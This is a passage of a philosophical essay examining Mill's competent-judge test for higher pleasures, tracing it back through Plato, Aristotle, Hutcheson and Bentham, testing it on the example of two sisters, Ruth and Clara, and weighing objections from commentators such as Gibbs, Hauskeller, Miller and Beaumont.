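# Higher pleasures and Mill's competent-judge test as an argument from welfare to the exercise of human faculties

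## Welfare, perfection and the ranking of pleasures before Mill

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), the English philosopher and economist, held that some pleasures are better in kind than others. To find out which of two pleasures is better, he proposed seeing which one is preferred by most of the people who know both and are equally able to enjoy both. This is the competent-judge test, and those people are the competent judges. Mill applied the test to whole ways of life as well as to single pleasures. He thought the judges firmly preferred the life that uses the higher faculties, his term for intellect, imagination, feeling and moral sentiment. He published the argument in *Utilitarianism* in 1861, and philosophers have disputed it ever since.

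Mill's test matters for more than the ranking of pleasures. Many people think that nothing matters in the end except how well people's lives go for them. Others think it also matters, in itself, whether people develop their powers of thought and feeling. These concerns seem separate, and they can conflict in politics or education. If Mill is right, anyone who cares how well people's lives go already has reason to care whether they develop these powers.

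### Theories of welfare

Philosophers use "welfare" or "wellbeing" for whatever is good for a person in itself. Wealth does not qualify, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains, because it is valuable only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines welfarism as the view that well-being is the only value, meaning that nothing else is valuable in itself. A welfarist still has to decide what makes a life go well. Most writers follow Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in sorting the answers into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* reproduces this division and then criticises it.

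Welfare and perfection can diverge, as the following example shows. Ruth, a translator of novels, comes into enough money at forty-five to stop working. She now spends her days watching television, eating good meals, taking long baths and sitting in the garden. She sleeps well and likes her neighbours. She no longer practises her languages or her cello, and she does not miss them. Her sister Clara still translates, but sleeps worse and complains more than Ruth does.

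According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. A hedonist therefore compares how the sisters feel over the years, and if Ruth feels better overall, her unused abilities are no loss to her. A desire theorist looks at whether each sister gets what she wants, and Ruth does. Some desire theorists count only what a person would want for herself if fully informed. This changes little for Ruth, who knows what translating is like, but it might change a lot for someone who had never learned a second language. An objective list theorist holds that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. If knowledge or achievement is on the list, Ruth's life lacks something however content she is.

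Perfectionism is the view that developing and exercising characteristic human capacities is good in itself. A perfectionist will also find a lack in Ruth's life, but this could mean either that the life is worse for Ruth or only that it is a less excellent example of a human life. Roger Crisp (2019), in *Shaftesbury, Hutcheson and Mill on Pleasure and Virtue*, notes that a person may accept that living virtuously would perfect her nature and still deny that it would advance her own good. Saying only that Ruth is wasting her gifts therefore gives a welfarist no reason to be concerned.

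### The bridge argument

Mill's test offers a way across this gap, which makes it natural to call the inference the bridge argument. It runs as follows.

1. What is good for a person depends on what she would enjoy or prefer if she were fully acquainted with the alternatives.
2. People fully acquainted both with a life that exercises the higher faculties and with a life that leaves them mostly idle prefer the active life.
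3. So the active life is better for her.
4. A welfarist cares about whatever makes lives go better for those who live them, and so has reason to care about the exercise of the higher faculties.

The argument is attractive because its premises don't mention perfection or excellence. However, premise 1 concerns what this particular woman would prefer, while premise 2 concerns what other people do prefer. The conclusion therefore needs the further assumption that she would react as they did, even though people's tastes plainly differ.

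The argument can also fail in three other ways. First, people who know both lives may choose the idle one, divide evenly, or choose the active one out of duty or pride rather than greater enjoyment. Second, the argument is circular if someone picks the judges for their devotion to the higher faculties and then presents that devotion as a finding. Third, there may be no qualified judges, since anyone who has lived one life long enough to know it may have lost the capacity to enjoy the other, or may never have had it.

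Much also depends on how the judges' preference relates to the value of the life they prefer. On the constitutive reading, their preference makes that life better, as votes make a candidate the winner. On the evidential reading, their preference is a sign that the life is better for some other reason, as a thermometer reading is a sign of fever. If the constitutive reading is correct, a body of fully acquainted judges cannot be wrong, and if a later generation of them preferred baths to books, baths would be better. If the evidential reading is correct, the judges can err, and anyone who relies on them has to explain what else makes the active life better. A hedonist has to answer that it is pleasure, because any other answer threatens to make the judges' preference evidence for a different theory.

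### The philosopher as judge

More than two thousand years before Mill, Plato had Socrates settle a dispute about pleasure, in Book IX of the *Republic*, by asking who was fit to judge it. Socrates divides the soul into three parts. A person learns with the first, gets angry and pursues victory and good repute with the second, and with the third desires food, drink and sex, and loves money as the means to them. Each part has its own pleasure, and one part rules in each person, so there are three types of people: lovers of wisdom, of honour and of gain.

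The lover of gain, the lover of honour and the philosopher each say that their own life is the most pleasant. The lover of gain sees no value in honour or learning unless they produce money. The lover of honour thinks the pleasure of money vulgar and dismisses learning that brings no reputation as "fume and moonshine". The philosopher calls the other pleasures necessary, meaning that he would have no use for them if he were not forced to have them. Socrates says that they disagree about which life is more pleasant or free from pain, and not merely about which is more honourable, so he is comparing the lives by the hedonist's own standard.

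In Book IX of Plato's Republic, Socrates proposes three criteria for ranking the pleasures of gain, honour and learning: experience, intelligence and discussion. The philosopher has had to taste the pleasures of gain since childhood. He also knows the pleasure of honour, because honour comes to anyone who succeeds in what he sets out to do. But the lover of gain need never taste the pleasure of learning how things truly are, and could not easily do so if he tried. Intelligence and reasoned discussion also belong especially to the philosopher. Socrates therefore accepts the philosopher's ranking, which puts learning first, honour second and gain last.

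Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, finds that this passage closely parallels Mill's. Plato and Mill both ask which pleasures are better simply as pleasures, base the answer on experience combined with reflection, and disregard the judgments of people who know only one of the pleasures being compared. But Gibbs doubts that Mill was aware of any influence. Mill reread all of Plato in Greek in 1865 to review a book about Plato, and his complaints in that review suggest that he had not noticed the similarity to his own recent argument.

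The obvious weakness is in the word "taste". A philosopher who ate well as a boy and once sold a house at a profit has tasted the pleasures of gain, but he has not lived for gain. Lee Franklin, in *Pleasure and Subjectivity in the Republic IX 'Authority Argument'*, argues that Plato's own psychology makes this difficulty worse. The part of the soul that rules a person shapes how that person enjoys everything, so a glutton and a philosopher may share a favourite dish and still enjoy eating quite differently. Nobody, then, can have another type's enjoyment without becoming that type of person. Defenders of Plato have answered that the comparison is between whole lives, and that the money-lover miscalculates how much pleasure his own contains. Franklin replies with the case of a successful executive who has secured a comfortable life for herself and her family. She finds her life deeply satisfying,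 would find philosophy charmless and often painful, and is right that she would enjoy the philosopher's life less.

Franklin's own solution is to treat a person's enjoyment of an activity as a more or less accurate measure of how pleasant the activity really is. A trained musician hears more of what there is to enjoy in a sonata than a novice does. Similarly, on this interpretation, the philosopher takes exactly as much pleasure in each activity as it really holds, while the executive takes too much in her own pursuits and too little in philosophy. This evidential reading of the judge requires a standard of how pleasant an activity really is. Plato supplies one only in the argument that follows, where he describes pleasure as a filling with what suits our nature and locates our true nature in reason. On the same account, the relief of pain only seems like pleasure by contrast with the pain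 that preceded it.

Franklin's reading makes Plato consistent but much less useful to anyone who wants to build the bridge argument on him. On this reading, the philosopher's word carries authority only for those who already accept that human beings are chiefly rational and that their fulfilment lies in using their reason. That is most of what a perfectionist believes, and the bridge argument was supposed to derive it from premises about preference alone. Brooks Sommerville (2019), in *Pleasure and the Divided Soul in Plato's Republic Book 9*, disagrees with Franklin about the structure, since he finds no sign that the later argument depends on the earlier one. But he does not think the passage would persuade a philosopher either. He thinks Plato aimed it at listeners ruled by something other than reason, and notes that Socrates reserves the title of "greatest and most decisive" for the next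 argument. On neither interpretation is the appeal to an experienced judge sufficient by itself.

In the *Philebus*, a later dialogue, Plato uses a different kind of test, one that needs no expert. Socrates asks a young man named Protarchus whether he would be willing to live his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that he would need nothing more. Socrates then takes away everything that is not pleasure. Without mind or knowledge, Protarchus would not know whether he was enjoying himself. He would have no memory of past pleasure and no true opinion that he was having any now, and without the power of calculation he could not look forward to more. This would be the life of a mollusc or an oyster. "And can we choose such a life?" Socrates asks, and Protarchus is speechless. He then rejects the opposite life, which has intellect but neither pleasure nor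 pain, and says that everyone without exception would prefer a mixture of pleasure and intellect.

Nobody has been a mollusc, so nobody can be fully acquainted with both lives, and the test has to rely on imagination. Its result can be interpreted in two ways. Protarchus may see that he wants something besides pleasure, in which case hedonism is false. Or he may see that pleasure itself needs a mind. *The jellyfish's pleasures*, an article on the passage, takes it to reduce to absurdity the idea that a life could be most pleasant without cognition, and a hedonist could agree with that. On either interpretation, the test counts only against a life with no thought at all, and Ruth has memory, opinions and plans. Preferring some use of the mind to none does not establish a preference for more use over less.

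Aristotle came closer to her case when he wrote that "no one would choose to live with the mind of a child" for a whole lifetime, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy. Gibbs quotes the remark as an anticipation of Mill. A child does think and remember, so the comparison is between a less and a more developed mind, as the bridge argument requires. But Aristotle expects everyone to agree, and he does not explain how an adult could compare the two fairly.

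Socrates also says in the *Philebus* that anyone who chose one of the unmixed lives would do so out of ignorance or some unfortunate necessity. Under this rule, no dissenting choice could count as evidence, so the test risks presupposing its result. Any later version of the test runs the same risk if people who choose wrongly are held never to have been qualified judges.

### Ranking pleasures by dignity and by amount

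In eighteenth-century Britain, moralists who were broadly hedonists revived the appeal to a competent judge. Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746), who held the chair of moral philosophy at Glasgow, identified a person's happiness with pleasant perceptions and thought of public happiness as the sum of such perceptions. As Crisp reports it, Hutcheson's scale has bodily pleasures at the bottom, followed by those of elegance, the arts and the sciences, and then those of sympathy. He defended ranking sympathy this high by remarking that we do not envy a person who has every bodily and intellectual pleasure but no social ones. Higher still are the pleasures of conscience, which arise when a person reflects on having acted well, and Hutcheson tended to put those of piety at the top. He imagined a fly or a maggot, which knows only the lowest kind of pleasure, convinced that its own pleasures surpassed all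 others. He answered it, citing Plato, by appealing to a judge who has experienced all the kinds.

Some of the differences Hutcheson expects this judge to detect are differences only in amount. He argues that sensual pleasures are brief, end in satiety and leave nothing agreeable to look back on, whereas a good deed gives pleasure each time one remembers it. A section of his *Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* compares the pleasures of the several senses by "intenseness and duration". But he later added the words "or Dignity of the Enjoyment" to a rule in that book that had measured pleasures of equal duration by their intensity alone. Dignity seems to be an excellence that a pleasure has apart from its intensity. Hutcheson also thought that people have a special sense for it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* describes as taking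 pleasure in activities specifically adapted to human nature.

Crisp distinguishes between which things are good for people and what makes them good. Hutcheson was for most purposes a hedonist about the first, since he counted only pleasures. He seems not to have been a hedonist about the second, because on his view a pleasure's dignity could add to its value independently of its pleasantness. If so, his ranking favours the exercise of human powers because it measures pleasures partly by a perfectionist standard. A strict hedonist can count dignity only so far as it makes the experience more pleasant.

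Crisp raises a further doubt about the judges when discussing the Earl of Shaftesbury (1671–1713), who used the same argument before Hutcheson. Suppose that virtuous people who know both kinds of pleasure do choose virtue. Many of them would say that they chose virtue itself, for moral reasons, and not the pleasure of it. Their choice would then be no evidence about which life is more pleasant. This objection does not depend on showing that the judges prefer the lower pleasures.

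Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the founder of English utilitarianism and a friend of Mill's father, tried to measure pleasures without any appeal to their dignity. A memory verse in his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) lists six measures of a pleasure or pain: "Intense, long, certain, speedy, fruitful, pure". The first four are how strong the feeling is, how long it lasts, how likely it is to occur and how soon. Fruitfulness is the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and purity is the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. Adding up the pleasures and the pains separately and comparing the totals gives a balance for each person. When several people are involved, the calculation also includes their number, which Bentham called extent.

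The list has no entry for which faculty a pleasure exercises, but cultivated pleasures can still do well by it. An hour of learning the cello may be less intense than an hour in the bath and may include some pain, but it is fruitful, since it makes possible years of playing. However, its claim to rank higher depends entirely on such effects, and Ruth's bath could outrank it.

Bentham drew this conclusion in *The Rationale of Reward*, while considering how governments should encourage the arts and sciences. He wrote that the value of the arts of amusement is exactly in proportion to the pleasure they yield. Prejudice apart, push-pin, a children's game played with pins, "is of equal value with the arts and sciences of music and poetry", and if it gives more pleasure it is worth more. He added that everybody can play push-pin while only a few relish poetry, and that the game is always innocent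 while poetry is not always so, because the poet's business is to stir up passions and prejudices.

Mill later quoted Bentham as saying that "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry", the version most people know. The Classical Utilitarianism Web Site's introduction to *The Rationale of Reward* calls it a charitable misquotation. Even the authentic sentence comes from an English text based on a French edition, which Étienne Dumont published in 1811 from manuscripts of the 1770s. Vergara (2011), in *Bentham and Mill on the "Quality" of Pleasures*, argues that the contrast between a Bentham who counted only quantity and a Mill who cared about quality is exaggerated. On his account, the value of a pleasure is its total contribution to a happy life, including the later enjoyments it makes possible and the harms it prevents, rather than how pleasant it is at the time. This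 is a fair correction regarding Bentham's calculus, which counts such later effects under fruitfulness and purity. It does less to soften the push-pin passage, in which Bentham calls every pre-eminence among the arts other than the pleasure they yield "altogether fanciful".

The same chapter also attacks expert judges, in a passage less well known than the push-pin sentence. Bentham complained that critics who purify the public taste are only "interrupters" of other people's pleasure. Joseph Addison had ridiculed acrostics, puppet-shows and poems in the shape of eggs. Readers who gave in to him lost a source of amusement, and those who held out earned their companions' contempt. Bentham saw no reason for people to be proud of outgrowing childish games, unless being hard to please is an advantage. He thought a child building houses of cards was happier than Louis XIV had been when building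 Versailles.

This is almost the reverse of Aristotle's remark about the mind of a child, and it raises a problem for the competent judge. An adult who finds card houses dull once knew the pleasure and can no longer feel it. His present preference for architecture does not by itself show whether architecture is better or he has lost a taste. Bentham assumed that the child is happier, and gave no more evidence for this than his opponents gave for poetry.

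Statements like these revived an old charge. Critics of Epicurus, the Greek philosopher who taught that pleasure is the good, had called his doctrine fit for swine, because if pleasure is all that makes a life good, a pig with enough of it lives as well as anyone. The Epicureans answered that the critics were the ones insulting human nature, because they assumed that people are capable only of a pig's pleasures. Utilitarians before Mill mostly supported this answer with considerations of the kind Bentham listed, saying that mental pleasures last longer, are safer and cost less.

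That defence is sound, but it makes the advantage of the mental pleasures depend on circumstances. Ruth's money has made her comforts lasting and safe, and she can easily afford them, so the usual arguments for the cello mostly no longer apply to her. A hedonist who still thinks she is missing something must claim that the pleasure of playing is better as a pleasure, whatever its duration or cost. Mill made that claim in 1861 and appealed to competent judges to support it.

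## Mill's test of 1861, step by step

Mill drafted the argument in a diary entry of March 1854, seven years before he published it. In the entry, which Gibbs quotes, Mill ranked a small amount of a higher happiness above a larger amount of a lower one, and he relied on the preference of people who know both to decide which is higher. He added that Socrates would rather be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied. The pig probably would not agree, but it knows only one side of the question. In the diary Mill reports only what Socrates would choose, but in the published text he wrote that it *is better* to be Socrates, and he spent most of the surrounding passage arguing from what Socrates would choose to what is better.

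In *Utilitarianism*, Mill accepts that mental pleasures have the practical advantages earlier utilitarians claimed for them. But he thinks utilitarians could also have claimed, "with entire consistency", that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others. People consider quality as well as quantity when they value anything else, and he finds it absurd to value pleasures by quantity alone.

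### Decided preference and refusal to exchange

Mill asks what could make one pleasure better than another, as a pleasure, other than there being more of it. He says there is "but one possible answer", which he gives in two sentences that seem to differ in meaning. In the first, he says that if almost everyone who has experienced two pleasures decidedly prefers one, and not from a feeling of moral obligation, that pleasure is the more desirable. In the second, he describes judges with a stronger attachment, who prefer one pleasure even though they know it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other "which their nature is capable of". He says the pleasure they prefer is so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters by comparison.

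If people who know both would rather spend an evening playing in a string quartet than watching television, the quartet is the more desirable pleasure. Suppose someone then offers them as much television as they can enjoy for the rest of their lives, with none of the frustrations of practising, on condition that they never play again. If they refuse, they show that the quartet is superior in quality. Miller (2020), in *John Stuart Mill on The Good Life*, points out that to "resign" a pleasure might mean losing it for good or giving up five minutes of it. Far more people would refuse the first than the second.

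Commentators disagree about whether Mill states two criteria or one. Miller, in *Mill's Utopian Utilitarianism*, finds two. In the basic test, the judges compare equal quantities of two pleasures, and their consensus is enough to show that one is of higher quality. The stricter test is whether they refuse to exchange it for the other, which shows that it is of vastly higher quality. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, argues instead that the two sentences build up a single condition, since Mill had announced only one answer. Mill had once complained that Bentham would never overstate a point for clarity and then qualify it, and Beaumont suggests that Mill uses this method here. Miller's interpretation seems to fit the wording better, because Mill draws a different conclusion in each sentence.

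Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, notes that Mill's sentence about refusing to exchange one pleasure for any quantity of another begins with "if". He infers that Mill need not believe any pleasure meets that standard. The sentence is conditional, but a few lines later Mill says that educated people "would not resign" what they have for the complete satisfaction of the desires they share with a fool, so he evidently thought some pleasures did meet it. The argument from welfare to the exercise of human faculties does not need this stronger claim, since a welfarist has reason to favour whatever is better for people, even if it is only slightly better. How much lower pleasure could outweigh a higher one is a separate dispute.

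Mill says he is explaining what he *means* by quality, or what *makes* one pleasure more valuable. This language suggests the constitutive reading, but Gibbs calls it misleading. If the judges' agreement created the difference in quality, a judge could find out the quality of her own pleasures only by learning how the panel had voted, like a citizen who could decide how to vote only after seeing the election result. Hauskeller (2011) makes a similar point in *No Philosophy for Swine* with the example of a buyer who copies a car dealer's own choice. The buyer assumes that the dealer prefers that car because it is better, not that the dealer's preference makes it better.

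Mill's defence of the judges also favours the evidential reading. He asks how anyone could find out which of two pains is more acute except by consulting people who have felt both. Sufferers do not make a toothache worse than a burn by agreeing that it is. However, as Hauskeller argues, the evidential reading requires Mill to say what the judges detect. Otherwise "quality" is only a name for whatever they prefer.

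### The judges and their verdict

Mill scatters the qualifications of a judge over several pages. There are four.

- She has experienced both pleasures.
- She is equally capable of appreciating and enjoying both.
- Her preference does not rest on a feeling of moral obligation.
- She has "habits of self-consciousness and self-observation", and so notices what she feels.

A competent judge must have felt the pleasure in question. As Miller says, someone who has never learned to like classical music does not become a judge of it by sitting through a symphony. Crisp raised a doubt about Shaftesbury's virtuous judges, who may choose virtue for moral reasons rather than for its pleasure. Mill's rule about moral obligation partly answers this doubt because it excludes such preferences.

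Mill at first speaks of "all or almost all" the judges, but later says that the majority decides when they differ. He believes "there can be no appeal" from their decision.

An example of two sisters can show how the rules work. Clara still translates novels, while Ruth gave up translating for a life of comfort. We assume that both have enough money and that Ruth's television demands little of her. The second assumption is needed because Mill ranks pleasures, not pastimes. In Miller's example, a person who understands football well may get intellectual and aesthetic pleasure from watching a match. Nine people offer to say which sister's life is better to live.

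| Candidate | History | Prefers | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | Has translated for twenty-five years and never taken more than three weeks off | Clara's life | Out: she has not lived as Ruth does |
| Tom | Retired young with money; failed French at school | Ruth's life | Out: he has never enjoyed working in another language |
| Ruth | Translated for twenty years, then lived in comfort for six; foreign novels now bore her | Ruth's life | Out: she can no longer enjoy both |
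| Agnes | Translated for years, then took two years off and felt too guilty to enjoy them | Clara's life | Out: she cannot enjoy comfort |
| Paul | Has lived both ways and enjoys both, but thinks gifted people owe the world their work | Clara's life | Out, unless he would still prefer it with duty set aside |
| Simon | Has lived both ways; repeats what his friends say about literature | Clara's life | Out: he does not observe his own feelings |
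| Ines and Joan | Translated, took two years off, went back to work and still enjoy both | Clara's life | Both stay |
| David | Has the same history as Ines and Joan | Ruth's life | Stays |

The nine candidates favoured Clara's life by six to three before anyone checked their qualifications, and the three who qualified favour it by two to one. The conditions excluded four people who had voted for Clara's life and two who had not, so when applied evenly they do not by themselves favour the higher faculties. They might even disqualify Mill from some comparisons. Miller remarks that Mill's childhood involved little if any play, and that Mill may not have been entirely competent to judge some bodily pleasures.

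David's case is harder. Two out of three is a majority but not "almost all", so on Mill's original wording the panel has shown no decided preference. On his later wording the majority settles the matter, even though David disagrees and is as well qualified as the others. According to Beaumont, a person in David's position need not change his preference, but he must stop treating it as evidence that his favourite pleasure is the higher one. Gibbs similarly takes Mill to be identifying the way of life that is best in itself, which need not be the most rewarding for every individual. Both suggestions are sensible, but they weaken the bridge argument. If Ruth's tastes are like David's, the majority's verdict does not show that she would be better off working.

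Another objection is that Ines and Joan may prefer Clara's life only for its variety, since she has baths and dinners as well as novels. Saunders accepts this objection, which he takes from another critic, Kristin Schaupp. He replies that a fair test would compare an amount of one pleasure with an amount of the other, not with both together. He also thinks Mill was perhaps mistaken to shift from comparing pleasures to comparing whole "modes of existence".

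Hauskeller writes that if a fairy godmother offered him endless sexual pleasure on condition that he never read another book, he would refuse. He would almost certainly also refuse every book ever written if he had to give up all bodily pleasure in return. By Mill's stricter criterion, each pleasure would then be superior to the other, which is impossible.

Beaumont thinks the objection is much weaker if Mill is ranking the enjoyment of a whole way of life rather than the separate activities within it. A person can then choose dessert over a book one evening without expressing any preference about whether to be a creature who reads. This is a reasonable way to read Mill, and the bridge argument does concern whole lives. But this reading doesn't separate the preference for variety from the preference for the higher faculties, which would require comparing lives with equally varied pleasures.

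### Dignity, happiness and content

Mill states the judges' preference without polling them. He calls it "an unquestionable fact" that people who know both ways of life, and can enjoy both equally, markedly prefer the one that employs their higher faculties. In support, he lists exchanges he expects people to refuse. Few would agree to become an animal for all the pleasures an animal can have. No intelligent person would consent to be a fool, and nobody with feeling and conscience would choose to be selfish and base, even if convinced that such people are more satisfied than they are. Mill makes one exception, for people so unhappy that they would trade places with almost anyone to escape.

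Saunders rejects the complaint that this proves nothing. Mill was answering critics such as the essayist Thomas Carlyle, who ridiculed utilitarianism as "pig philosophy" and already believed that some pursuits were nobler than others. Since they agreed about the preference, Mill only had to show that a utilitarian could accept it too. This defends Mill well against Carlyle, but it doesn't help the bridge argument, which must also persuade people who doubt that the preference exists, as Bentham would have.

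The refusals also concern extreme cases, as Gibbs points out. Mill compares an intelligent person with a fool, and a human being with a beast. He does not explicitly extend the claim to two properly human lives with different proportions of higher pleasures, though Gibbs thinks he meant to. Ruth is neither a fool nor a beast, so a reader could accept all of Mill's examples and still think that she has chosen well.

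Mill considers pride, the love of liberty, the love of power and the love of excitement as reasons why people refuse, and allows that some of these play a part. But he thinks the motive is best called "a sense of dignity", which he says all human beings have in some form, roughly in proportion to their higher faculties. It is so essential to the happiness of those who have it strongly that they could not desire anything that conflicts with it for more than a moment. Mill had already complained in an 1838 essay that Bentham overlooked this motive. In a passage from that essay quoted by Hauskeller, he described it as a feeling of exaltation or degradation that works independently of other people's opinion, or even against it.

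A sense of dignity could support the judges' verdict in two ways. It might enable them to recognise that translating is a nobler pleasure than lying in the bath, and better for that reason. Saunders interprets Mill this way, and the reading would explain what the judges detect. But nobility is not obviously a kind of pleasantness, and the philosopher T. H. Green later used this passage to argue that Mill had abandoned hedonism. Alternatively, the sense of dignity might itself be a source of pleasure and pain. Clara would feel degraded if she lived as Ruth does, and a hedonist can count that feeling like any other.

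This second account is safer for a hedonist, but it makes the verdict depend on a feeling that the change of life might remove. Mill says the sense of dignity varies roughly with the higher faculties. If six years of comfort weakened Clara's faculties, they would probably weaken her sense of dignity too, and she would stop feeling degraded. And if Ruth's sense of dignity was never strong, it gives her little reason to go back to work. Hauskeller notes that Mill makes dignity essential only to the happiness of people who have a strong sense of it, which leaves open the possibility that others thoroughly enjoy living like pigs.

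Mill denies that Clara gives up some happiness for the sake of her dignity. Anyone who thinks she does, he replies, has confused happiness with content. A person is content when her desires are satisfied, and this is easiest for someone with low capacities for enjoyment, because she wants less. A person of greater capacities will always find her happiness imperfect. But she does not envy the contented person, who is unaware of the imperfections only because she is unaware of the good that they qualify. Clara, for example, notices every clumsy sentence in her own translations because she knows how good a sentence can be.

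Mill concludes that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". The comparison assumes roughly equal circumstances, and "dissatisfied" does not have to mean miserable. Gibbs suggests that a dissatisfied Socrates may be happily absorbed in the early stages of a problem.

Mill's distinction between happiness and contentment shows only that a person may be less content and yet happier, not that she is. He defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and dissatisfaction is often painful. He also admits that a person of higher faculties is probably capable of more acute suffering, and open to it at more points. She is therefore happier only if the pleasures of those faculties are good enough to make up for the extra pain. Mill's only evidence that they are is the preference of the judges, so the argument depends on how well a judge such as Socrates knows both kinds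 of pleasure.

### Whether Socrates knows both sides

Mill says that if the fool or the pig disagrees with Socrates, it is "because they only know their own side of the question", while Socrates knows both. But Socrates has never been a fool or a pig, so Mill apparently relies on the appetites they share. Socrates has eaten when hungry, slept when tired, and probably enjoyed a stupid joke.

Alan Ryan, whom Gibbs quotes, did not think this was enough. He argued that a philosopher who is only "a half-hearted sensualist" cannot estimate the attractions of a debauched life, any more than a sensualist leafing through David Hume can estimate the pleasures of philosophy. Gibbs replies that a person can judge a way of life without having lived it, if he knows its main elements and knows people who have. Karl Marx could see, without working in a mill, that English factory workers led miserable lives.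 Socrates knew the elements of the sensual life, and he knew Alcibiades, an Athenian politician who lived it. He could also compare periods when he was free to philosophise with periods when he was not.

Gibbs is right that the test cannot require experience of a whole life, because then nobody could judge between two careers. But his examples work best for misery. Hunger and exhaustion are bad in small amounts, and anyone who has felt them a little can work out that a life full of them is worse. A fool's contentment is harder to imagine from samples, because much of it consists in not noticing that anything is missing. An idle afternoon would not have shown it to Socrates, who would still rather have been arguing. Beaumont's interpretation makes this problem worse. He contrasts the mind of Socrates eating dessert with that of a pig eating it, to show that a way of life affects the pleasures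 within it. If the difference is as large as his argument requires, Socrates has never had the pig's pleasure.

Allowing imagination and the company of others to replace direct experience also creates a problem for Mill. Gibbs accepts that the same reasoning works in the other direction. Alcibiades was ashamed of his own life when he listened to Socrates, and a former British prime minister regretted all his life that he had not gone to university. But if people can value philosophy without direct experience of it, some can also reject it that way, and Mill can no longer dismiss them all for knowing only one side.

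Mill's comparison of the educated person with the ignoramus suits his purpose best, though it has attracted the least attention. Anyone who learned to read as an adult or took up music at forty has lived both with and without that learning. If such people almost never wish their learning away, that is real evidence, and better than any Socrates could give about the life of a pig. But it comes from people who went from ignorance to learning, while the objections Mill himself considers concern people who moved in the opposite direction.

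### Temptation and the tender plant

Mill raises two objections to his claim about the judges. The first is that many people capable of the higher pleasures sometimes postpone them for the lower ones. He answers that they do so from "infirmity of character", while fully appreciating that the higher pleasures are better. He adds that people choose the nearer good over the greater one even when both are bodily. For example, they ruin their health by overindulgence although they know that health matters more.

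This is a sound point about choice, but it makes preferences harder to observe. Hauskeller assumes that someone who prefers one pleasure to another will pick it whenever he is free to, and he easily shows that opera-lovers do not always pick the opera. But Mill plainly uses "preference" to mean what people favour "knowingly and calmly", which may differ from what they choose on a given night. The evidence must then come largely from what people say, and they may say they prefer opera because it makes them look better. Mill's only protection against this is the requirement that judges observe themselves carefully.

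The second, more serious objection is that many people are enthusiastic in youth about everything noble but sink into indolence and selfishness as they grow older. They appear to have tried both kinds of life and settled on the lower. Mill replies that they never chose the lower pleasures over the higher, because they had already become incapable of the higher before they devoted themselves entirely to the lower. The capacity for nobler feelings, he writes, is in most people "a very tender plant, easily killed". Hostile influences or mere lack of nourishment can kill it, and in most young people it soon dies if their work and company do not exercise it. They then turn to inferior pleasures because these are the only ones they can get or can still enjoy.

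Hauskeller thinks the two replies contradict each other, since in one people know that the higher pleasure is better and choose the lower anyway, while in the other nobody does so voluntarily. But the first reply covers occasional lapses by people who can still enjoy both kinds of pleasure, and the second covers a permanent change in people who no longer can. Repeated lapses may lead to the permanent change. Beaumont observes that a person who consistently chose dessert over reading would not keep up the capacities that reading requires. She might then lose, through many small choices, a way of life that she would never have agreed to give up.

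Ruth fits this account only in part. Mill blames lack of time and opportunity, and she had plenty of both. She stopped translating because she wanted to, while she could still do it well and presumably still enjoyed it. That looks like a counterexample. Mill could reply that when she stopped, she knew the life of comfort only from weekends and holidays, so she was not yet acquainted with both ways of life. Six years later she knows comfort thoroughly but cannot enjoy a foreign novel, so she may never have been qualified to judge between the two.

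### Whether any vote could count against Mill

Together, Mill's replies can account for almost anyone who prefers the lower pleasures. On his account, someone who chooses them occasionally is weak, and someone who always chooses them has lost the capacity for higher ones. Hauskeller calls the result "blatantly circular". We have to consult competent judges to learn which pleasures are higher, but we can recognise competent judges only by their preference for the higher pleasures.

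Mill defines competence by what a person has experienced and can enjoy, not by whether she agrees with him, so in principle someone could check it before asking for her verdict. He also lets the majority decide when competent judges disagree, which would be pointless if competence required agreeing with him. Hauskeller separately objects to this rule by asking what would prevent the dissenting judges from being the majority. Nothing would, and a majority for the lower pleasures would show that Mill was wrong. This possibility is the best reason for thinking that the test is not circular.

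The weakness is in how Mill applies the conditions. A wine merchant may reasonably exclude a taster who has a cold, because there are ways to detect a cold without asking which wine the taster likes. Mill needs a similar way to detect that someone has lost the capacity for higher pleasures, but he does not offer one. He says "I do not believe" that people who sink into indolence chose it. One possible check would be for Ruth to spend six months reading novels with a good teacher. If she came to enjoy them again and still calmly preferred her baths, her preference would count against Mill. If she felt nothing, he could fairly exclude her. Without such a check, nobody can tell whether she has lost the ability to enjoy translating or has found something she likes more.

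Even with a reliable check, the panel might be biased. Suppose a hundred translators each take two years off, and at the end half prefer translating and half prefer comfort. The first fifty go back to translating and so keep their ability to enjoy it. The other fifty do not, and after ten years forty of them have lost the taste for it. Anyone who convened a panel then and applied Mill's conditions strictly would find sixty qualified judges, fifty of whom favoured translating. The even split would have become a five-to-one majority because those who prefer the lower pleasures gradually cease to qualify as judges. To avoid this, someone would have to question all hundred at the end of the two years.

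The same reasoning could disqualify judges who prefer the higher pleasures. Adults who stop playing games may lose the ability to enjoy them, as Bentham's remarks about card houses suggest, and scholars may lose the ability to enjoy doing nothing. Mill describes only the capacity for nobler feelings as a "tender plant". Experiments would be needed to show whether it fades faster than other capacities, or fades at all.

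Gibbs describes people whom neither of Mill's replies seems to cover. They are decent and intelligent, and they enjoy using their higher faculties from time to time in study, the arts or politics, but they do not wish to devote their lives to these things. They want more physical and passive pleasure than Mill would think ideal. They approve of living this way on reflection, so they are not giving in to temptation, and they still use their higher faculties, so they have not lost the capacity. If there are many such people, they are the strongest evidence against Mill's claim. Mill says only that "it may be questioned" whether anyone equally open to both kinds of pleasure ever calmly preferred the lower.

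### Nobleness as a benefit to others

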